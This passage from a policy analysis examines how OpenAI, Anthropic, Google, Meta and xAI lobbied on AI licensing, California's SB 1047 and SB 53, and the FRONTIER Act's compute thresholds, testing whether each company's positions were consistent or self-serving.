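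A developer may also worry about being responsible for what others do to its model. The trade groups asked California to clarify that a developer's duties under SB 53 end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies the model. That would matter most to open-weight developers, since they cannot control who modifies their models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" when it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. That is reasonable on safety grounds, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards, but closed developers would never face this trigger. The bill also adds the compute used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. On one reading, a startup that fine-tunes a very large open model would be counted as having used all of the original model's compute, which would make it a frontier developer.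 Its spending would be far below the thresholds for the upper tiers, but a lawyer might still advise it to choose a smaller model.

The second route is more plausible than the first because it concerns companies that compete directly with the leaders. It depends on a law's duties as well as its size limits, so a bill can have generous exemptions and still favour closed models.

Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute limit covers more companies each year. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today and the price falls by a third each year. After five years it would cost about $13 million, which many startups could afford. Epoch AI warns that regulators using compute thresholds will have to deal with a large number of models or raise the thresholds over time. SB 53's revenue limit would exempt such startups from its heavier duties, but the EU's strictest tier has no revenue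 limit.

The thresholds can also exempt too much. As training methods improve, models below the limit may become as dangerous as today's largest ones. The law would then burden big developers but miss some of the danger, which would hurt the public and help small rivals.

The laws differ in how their thresholds are updated. Congress tied the small-batch revenue limit for toymakers to inflation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense.

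Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the thresholds but never lower them. It could release companies that the law no longer needed to cover, but covering a dangerous model below the thresholds would require a new act of Congress. A company that wanted the law to burden small rivals would gain little from this arrangement, but it would suit a large company that hoped the thresholds would one day rise above its own size.

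## OpenAI and the licensing of powerful models, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Companies would need the government's permission before releasing such a model, which California's and New York's AI laws do not require. Two years later Altman told senators that a prior approval process would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI again asked Congress for mandatory rules.

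### What Altman proposed in 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a check on whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

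Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he would rather define the line by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents. He thought start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the line should have a lighter framework but still follow some rules, because a small model can also do great harm. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

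The proposal would not have excluded small companies from most of the market. But an agency that exempts small companies can still protect the leaders if it is slow to license new rivals, as the Civil Aeronautics Board was with trunk airlines.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, not for what current models could do. He said this might take a long time. OpenAI would therefore probably not have needed a licence for anything it was selling, although a low threshold based on persuasion might have covered its newest model, GPT-4. The company said it had already spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. On the burden test, the proposal would have burdened OpenAI little at first but could have burdened it heavily later, since OpenAI expected to be among the first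 to reach the threshold.

### Microsoft's blueprint and the charge of a moat

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed Altman's call the following week in a white paper called *Governing AI*, which went into more detail than he had. Under its proposal, a developer would notify a new regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, have both its own staff and outsiders test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. The threshold would start as an amount of compute and later become a set of capabilities.

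Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centres that test or run these models. Operators would have to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Microsoft rents out data centres, and a company of its size could get such a licence more easily than a small cloud provider. It did say that developers should be able to choose among several licensed providers or build their own facilities. But if a powerful model may run only in licensed data centres, its developer can hardly publish the weights for anyone to download. Altman had said he did not want to stop open-source work, so Microsoft's version was harsher on open developers than his.

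Critics often call licensing an attempt to build a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors away. Some people at the hearing had already raised that danger. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and industry critic, warned of rules that look like action but only "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that interests usually capture the agencies that are supposed to regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that rules can help big companies get bigger.

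None of them accused Altman of wanting this. Marcus favoured a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs, and said that Altman's sincerity about the risks was obvious to someone sitting next to him. But that October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta published the weights of its models, so it had a commercial reason to oppose licensing, just as Microsoft had one to like licensed data centres.

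IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with Altman about the agency and wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI. This approach also suited IBM, because it would put much of the burden on the businesses that buy IBM's AI.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

A month after the hearing, TIME published documents about OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act, obtained through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a June 2022 meeting with European Commission officials and a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent that September. The company's main concern was the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk in itself, even though people could use it in high-risk ways.

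The paper made several specific requests:

- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling duties were enough.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for an official assessment.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should not count as high-risk.

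The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It created a separate category for "foundation models", whose developers had to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. The law adopted in 2024 kept this basic design.

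OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but the documents don't prove that it was responsible. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, and that since then the Act had changed substantially and the company had spoken publicly about the technology's progress. The dates partly support this. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so TIME was partly comparing the company's views in different years. But Altman was still criticizing the Act in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, and then withdrew the warning.

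Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made a criticism that is harder to answer. OpenAI's paper described the company's safety measures at length, but used them to argue that its systems should not be in the high-risk category. If the measures were as good as the company said, it could have proposed them as a legal minimum for everyone.

In Brussels, OpenAI wanted strict duties to depend on how people use a model, as IBM did in Washington, but in the Senate Altman wanted them to depend on what a model can do. Either approach would have spared the models OpenAI was then selling from the heaviest duties.

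### From licences to voluntary testing

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. It also endorsed a Senate bill from Maria Cantwell and Todd Young that would have made the federal AI safety institute permanent and had it develop voluntary standards. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws and replace them with a system in which companies would voluntarily cooperate with a federal body on testing. This was a change from 2023, when Altman had wanted a federal agency that could shut a company out of the market.

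Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, criticized SB 1047 and asked how harmful "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

The question was loaded, since few witnesses would defend a process that the chairman had just called heavy-handed, and most of Altman's explanation was about access to data, chips and infrastructure. Even so, the agency he had described in 2023 was a prior approval process, and he did not make an exception for the most capable models. He had another chance when Senator Brian Schatz soon asked whether self-regulation was enough. Without mentioning licensing, Altman said that it was not and that some policy was good, but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far"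 as he learned more about how the world works.

Earlier in the hearing, Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." OpenAI had endorsed Cantwell's bill on the subject less than a year earlier.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was one of those witnesses. He agreed with Altman about prior approval and warned that it would slow innovation. Microsoft's reversal is clearer than OpenAI's. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), written four months after the company's blueprint, had endorsed a licensing framework from Blumenthal and Hawley.

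### Back to mandatory rules in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing some advanced models before their release. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the talks took place before the wide release of GPT-5.6, and that Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI also submitted its next model, Astra, for review. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the review is voluntary, can give officials up to 30 days of access, and follows a framework that the White House does not plan to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the review is.

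OpenAI made several policy proposals during the same months. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested an international body that could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and include China (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In June OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on state safety laws and for a stronger CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

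In September OpenAI asked for binding law. Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes Lehane saying that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company also backed the independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act.

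In a post on September 9, OpenAI also promised to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, whether or not the government helped. It said it would advocate international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant giving up more capable models. A binding rule of that kind could hurt OpenAI's business far more than an audit would. But OpenAI gives up very little by advocating one, so its advocacy isn't strong evidence of principled support unless it accepts terms that would stop its own development.

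The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a new department to comply. This is a fair point about the burden test, but it matters less if the law covers only companies with very large budgets.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's request also includes evaluation "gates" before a model's release. These might mean that an agency could block a release, which would be close to the licences of 2023, or only that the company must run certain tests before making its own decision. The reported requests do not include a licence.

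OpenAI still wanted a smaller role for the states. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state has the necessary expertise and access. OpenAI wanted Congress to incorporate the states' approaches into a single national regime. Unlike in its 2025 position, the national rules would be mandatory.

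### The consistency test, year by year

The table compares OpenAI's main public message in each period with what it asked for or did elsewhere.

| Period | Main public message | What it asked for or did elsewhere | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | License the most capable future models | Asked the EU not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk | Mostly, because the licences were for later models |
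| 2024 | The federal government should set standards | Endorsed a bill for voluntary standards, opposed SB 1047 | Yes, but it had stopped pressing for licences |
| 2025 | Some policy is good, but prior approval would be "disastrous" | Asked the White House for voluntary testing and preemption of state laws | Yes, but both conflict with 2023 |
| 2026 | Congress should pass mandatory national rules | Took part in voluntary reviews, backed a bill with independent reviews | Yes, on the public record |

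OpenAI's positions are fairly consistent within each period but badly inconsistent between 2023 and 2025. The test of consistency is much weaker for the later years, because the evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of things OpenAI chose to publish, and a company can easily make its public statements agree with each other. For the earlier European lobbying, TIME had official records and an unpublished paper. ExxonMobil's public record on the carbon tax also looked better before the McCoy recording was released.

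### Four explanations for the change

**Offering to accept licensing carried little risk.** No licensing bill was before Congress when Altman testified. His testimony probably did not make a new federal agency much more likely, and the senators praised him warmly for it, so even a self-interested company could have made the offer. On the other hand, Blumenthal and Hawley were looking for a plan and published one that September. Altman told Axios in 2026 that he had expected Congress to act. If he did, he can't have thought the offer was risk-free, though a recollection from three years later is weak evidence.

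OpenAI may have changed its mind on the merits, which is close to Altman's own account. Between the 2023 and 2025 Senate hearings, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without the disasters he had warned about, and Chinese developers narrowed the American lead. He told Senator Cruz that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", which would make any delay from licensing more damaging. A sensible person could change position for these reasons. But in 2023 Altman had already listed losing ground to China among the dangers of a regulatory agency, and in 2025 he never told the senators what had changed his view of licensing.

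**The political setting changed.** In 2023 the senators were asking for an agency, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pressed the witnesses to support licences. In 2025 Cruz called even voluntary guidance harmful, and Schatz, a Democrat, said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the new mood. A principled company might also drop a proposal that no legislator will sponsor and pursue something achievable, which would explain silence about licensing but not the claim that prior approval would be disastrous.

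OpenAI's positions may have been compatible all along, because a company can consistently want strict control of the most dangerous models and light duties for ordinary tools. This explains the European lobbying well, since GPT-3 was far from the kind of model that Altman wanted to license. But his answer in 2025 can't have been only about ordinary tools, because Cruz had just given SB 1047 as an example of overregulation, and that bill was aimed at the largest models. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* also claims continuity, saying that the company has long wanted CAISI to evaluate advanced models, but evaluation by CAISI is not the same as a licence.

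OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this explanation better. Altman had tied licensing to future capabilities, and Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for its hacking ability. The company called for mandatory rules in the same month it was preparing Astra for release. But the timing also fits the political explanation, because the administration was already reviewing models by then.

The best explanation for what OpenAI did in Brussels is that it was compatible with the company's support for licensing. Politics better explains what Altman said in 2025. Microsoft made a similar reversal, so a private change of mind at OpenAI is less likely to have been the main cause, although the two companies had close commercial ties and may have influenced each other. If politics was the main cause, the 2023 offer also committed OpenAI to less than it seemed to, because the company could withdraw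 it as soon as the audience changed.

Some evidence could still help distinguish between the explanations. Altman promised to give Kennedy details of the safety tests and Ossoff a list of capabilities for the licensing threshold. Precise, demanding answers would suggest that he wanted a real law. Internal messages would help even more, particularly if they showed executives arguing against licensing before the November 2024 election, since a change that began after the election would look political.

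Blumenthal and Hawley also introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill was milder than licensing but closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than most bills since. If OpenAI privately told the senators' staff which changes would win its support, that would count against the idea that its support for licensing had only ever been an offer that committed it to little. OpenAI could also say now whether its proposed gates would let an agency refuse a release, and whether it would accept a refusal for a model like Astra.

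## California's SB 1047: what each company asked for and what it did next

When Altman asked the Senate for licensing, there was no bill that OpenAI could accept or reject. California's SB 1047 gave AI companies one in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Two weeks before the final votes, legislators rewrote much of the bill to meet objections from industry and others. We can therefore compare each company's objections with what it did after some of them were resolved.

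### What the bill required

By June the bill would have imposed a long list of duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out these duties for a hearing.

- Before training, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to name the tests the developer would run and give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.
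- The developer had to be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. Copies that other people had downloaded did not count.
- From 2028, it needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model.
- It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it could not stop or punish employees who took concerns to the attorney general.
- A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors, review yearly certifications from developers and update the definition of a covered model.
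- The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Nobody had to have suffered harm first.

Cloud companies also had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. They and AI developers had to publish uniform prices.

The committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime. That was nearly right. No official would have had to approve a model, but from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The bill was still milder than the licensing agency Altman had described a year earlier.

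### What the opponents wrote

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were a matter of national security, that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was almost true, but Kwon did object to having the state's attorney general and a state board oversee the safety protocols. Wiener could have met that objection only by dropping the bill.

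The argument for federal expertise is serious, but none of the three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have required developers to test a model before releasing it. The bills would have backed the federal AI safety institute, research computing and AI education. Kwon also never mentioned liability or audits, the parts of SB 1047 most likely to cost OpenAI money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists third-party evaluations and incident reports among OpenAI's objections, but Kwon objected to neither in his letter.

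Google registered as "oppose unless amended". It told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Like OpenAI, it preferred federal rules.

Meta registered only "concerns", but its letter was at least as harsh as Google's. Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times by that August. It had the clearest commercial reason to fight the bill and the best technical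 argument against it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable steps to keep even modified copies of their models from causing critical harm, but someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

The trade groups opposed the bill from the start. In March a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue and that a state law would add confusion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, was part of the coalition.

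The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters. Attacking those protections would have been awkward that summer, because Vox had recently reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their stock. In public letters, companies raise the objections they are comfortable making, which may not be the ones they care about most.

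### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic objected to the whistleblower clauses and to much else in the bill. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page "support if amended" letter. The company wrote that it did not support the bill as written, would support it if legislators made every change it listed, and "may or may not" support it if they made only some.

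Anthropic's main request was to replace most enforcement before harm with liability after it. Companies would still have to publish a protocol, but they would decide what went into it. The state could act before any harm only if a company had no protocol, violated the one it had, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist.

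Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety protocol, and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic worried that officials who had never built AI models might require the wrong tests.

This is a reasonable argument about a young science, but accepting it would give up a lot, because liability deters poorly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $100 billion catastrophe (the figures are invented). The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $200 million. It would not spend $500 million to remove the risk, even though the public would be better off if it did. A fine for inadequate testing avoids this problem because the state can collect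 it while the company is still solvent. Compulsory insurance might also help. Anthropic's next letter, but not this one, mentioned insurance regulation as one option.

### What the August amendments changed

Legislators amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results, as described in Calvin's list and in a second letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to Newsom on August 21.

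| What Anthropic asked for | What legislators did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or imminent risk, but still let the attorney general seek court orders earlier | Mostly |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Added this factor | Yes |
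| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved its main powers to an existing agency | Partly |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Dropped it | Yes |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify customers | Kept it | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept broader protection | No |
| Drop the whistleblower duties that covered contractors | Let contractors rely on the developer's own reporting system | Partly |
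| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Removed the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Required publication, with a copy to the attorney general | Mostly |
| Expect less detail about tests before training begins | Required the details before release instead | Mostly |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a remedy, with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy | Mostly |
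| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit | No |

Anthropic told Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original bill and its own version, which seems fair.

Legislators, though, limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state punish a company for lying about its protocol even if nobody was harmed. Under the amended bill, as Calvin describes it, the attorney general could win a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk. A company that misdescribed its tests might have faced a court order but no fine.

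The amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. They required auditors to follow binding state rules instead of guidance, and allowed the attorney general to seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

Anthropic was not responsible for every change it had asked for. Startups had also complained about the pricing rule. Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator, a startup investor that opposed the bill, that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, according to The Markup.

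Some of Anthropic's requests would have served its own interests. The bill's uniform pricing could have made it harder for Anthropic to negotiate discounts on computing power, and the duty to identify customers would have fallen on Amazon and Google, which were both investors in Anthropic and its cloud suppliers. The whistleblower request is the hardest to defend. With that change, the bill would not have protected an employee who reported a model they thought was dangerous if the company was following the protocol it had written for itself. Anthropic said the original language could lead to leaks of its intellectual property.

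### How the opponents responded

As with the carbon tax bills, an objection to a clause says little about motive until legislators remove the clause and the company responds.

The trade groups did not change their position. Days after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification can fix" the bill. It also pointed out that many of its members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, an argument one would expect from companies trying to forestall a law. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". Legislators had already replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual negligence standard, which requires no guarantee and makes liability depend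 on whether the developer was at fault. The coalition still had other objections, such as the customer checks, but it kept using two that the amendments had largely answered.

NetChoice (2024), a trade group for internet companies, joined other groups in signing another letter urging a veto. They called the harms "theoretical" and the costs real. The bill was meant to prevent the first case of an AI model causing mass casualties, so the lack of earlier cases is a poor argument against it. The groups, including the R Street Institute, still found the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" after the changes, according to R Street's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*.

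Meta's objections are harder to dismiss. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta, said that its concerns from May about open-source development remained. The amendments had exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model, and had clarified that the original developer would be liable only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm. But a company that published its weights would still have had to take reasonable care over what strangers might do with them, so the amendments only partly addressed Meta's main objection.

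In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that legislators had improved the bill but feared that it could entrench the largest AI companies. If they were right, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all fighting a law that would have protected them. That is possible, because the companies may have disliked the liability more than they valued the protection, but their opposition makes it unlikely that the bill was meant to exclude competitors.

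### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom vetoed it mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The law would have exempted a small model making decisions in a dangerous setting but applied to a large one doing harmless work.

Wiener had restricted the bill to the largest developers partly to reassure startups. Governor Newsom vetoed it because it covered only the largest models, but he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security, and said a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

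He then asked a group of experts to recommend what the state should do instead, according to Wiener's office. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

### The four tests

The tightening test works badly here because the amendments, on balance, weakened the bill. The last column therefore shows what each company did after legislators amended it.

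| Company | Burden | Threshold | Consistency | After the bill was softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered, but already had a safety framework | Asked for no change in its letter | Praised the bill's aims, but backed only federal bills without binding safety duties | Opposed it |
| Google | Covered, but already had a safety framework | No known effort to shape it | Said "unless amended" while its trade group said no amendment would do | No public sign that it dropped its opposition |
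| Meta | Covered, and open release made compliance harder | Wanted relief for open-source developers | Registered only "concerns" while groups it belonged to fought the bill | Its open-source group said its concerns remained |
| Anthropic | Covered, but already had a safety framework | Wanted limits that the state could raise but not lower | Its two letters agree, but it described the bill more harshly in 2025 | Moved from "does not support" to qualified approval |
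| xAI | Covered, with no published framework | No known effort to shape it | Musk had called for regulation for years | Musk endorsed it |

The law would have cost all of its opponents money, so we can infer little about their motives from that burden. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, thought their real worry was liability, which he called "alien to tech". OpenAI's letter fits that view because it leaves out liability, though a company may do so simply because it considers the federal argument stronger.

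OpenAI looks most like ExxonMobil did on the carbon tax. It supported regulation in general, preferred a different kind from the one proposed, and gave legislators no list of changes that would win its support. In its favour, Altman had asked for a federal regulator in 2023, so the preference was not new. Fortune (2024) reported that, besides sending its letter, OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill, as did Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

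Google did worse on the consistency test than its registered position suggests. That position, "oppose unless amended", left room for a deal, but Google's trade association, the CCIA, belonged to a coalition that had ruled one out. Google may not have approved everything the CCIA signed, but it could have corrected the record and does not seem to have done so.

### Musk's endorsement

On August 26, two days before the Assembly vote, Elon Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He owned xAI, which the law would have covered. He had also co-founded OpenAI, which he had sued earlier that month.

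Excluding competitors is not an obvious motive for xAI to support the bill. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already published frameworks similar to the protocols the bill required, and xAI had not, so it would have had more work to do. It was also the newest of these companies and had the least revenue to pay for compliance. It is hard to see how higher market prices would have made up for xAI's extra costs.

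But Musk may have cared about more than xAI's profits. An owner willing to lose money to hurt a particular rival could pass the burden test for a bad reason, because the test assumes that companies want money. The endorsement also took Musk only one post, when the bill probably had enough votes in the Assembly. It might have influenced Newsom, although a Democratic governor had no particular reason to listen to Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump in July.

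In 2017, Musk urged US governors to regulate AI before it was too late. He still co-chaired OpenAI then and wouldn't found xAI for another six years. This is better evidence of his sincerity than the 2024 post, and we would think he probably believed in regulation even without that post.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or try to save it?

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on August 21, the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He praised the requirement that companies publish a protocol and be honest about it, because some companies had no such policy and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He thought the bill's remaining burdens were probably manageable.

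Critics of Anthropic say that it weakened the bill and then withheld its full support. They are right that it weakened enforcement. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's main means of acting before a disaster, and the legislators removed much of it. A purely self-interested company would also have written the July letter. The Senate had approved the bill 32 to 1, so it looked likely to pass, and a softer version would cost Anthropic less whatever happened.

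In early December 2026, Amodei said that the bill could not have become law unless at least one large AI company moved to a neutral or supportive position, and that he had been seeking the strongest version that could pass.

The 2024 record supports part of this. Anthropic wrote that July that most of the opposition came from provisions that were not essential to safety, and that removing them could broaden support for the bill, so Amodei did not invent the explanation two years later. Several of the requests also helped others more than Anthropic, which is not what a company trying to exclude rivals would have wanted. Anthropic asked for a generous limit on fine-tuning, which helped startups and people who build on open models. It also wanted the state to be able to raise the size thresholds over time, which would have exempted smaller developers first.

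Amodei's claim that the bill needed a large company's neutrality is harder to check. The veto shows only that neutrality was not enough. Legislators passed the bill over the industry's objections, so if he was right, neutrality was needed to get Newsom's signature.

That makes the August letter harder to explain. If Newsom was the obstacle and Anthropic was the only large developer that might tell him it supported the bill, its endorsement would have mattered more than at any earlier stage. A company that mainly wanted the strongest possible bill signed should have asked him to sign it. Amodei may have just been telling Newsom what he thought, including his doubts, and in July the company had promised support only if it got every change. In that case, though, he was giving an honest assessment of a bill he found acceptable, a more modest role than the one he described in 2026.

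Anthropic's later description of SB 1047 also counts against the company. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But in August 2024, Amodei had told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 let each company decide the details of its own protocol.

Still, the August letter is better evidence of principle than the July one. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have collected its amendments and then joined OpenAI in opposing the bill, or said nothing, as BP did in Washington State when legislators had met most of its conditions. Anthropic had little reason to fear that something harsher would follow if SB 1047 failed, since Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time. It got about half of what it wanted, and its objections shrank accordingly. Amodei also told Newsom that stricter, more prescriptive rules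 might make sense in as little as two or three years. Outsiders could then check whether Anthropic objected to strict rules in general or only to having them too early. The company's 2026 proposal to let the government block dangerous releases fits the second explanation.

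## California's SB 53: endorsing a law that codifies existing practice

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener shaped his next bill, SB 53, around their recommendations. It mainly requires developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

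In its letter of support, Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. This makes the endorsement hard to interpret, because a company may sincerely want such a law or may back it because it requires almost no change and earns the company some credit.

### What the law requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law sets no particular standards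 for these documents. A company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger to the authorities without retaliation, even if the company has broken no rule.

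The table compares the law with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
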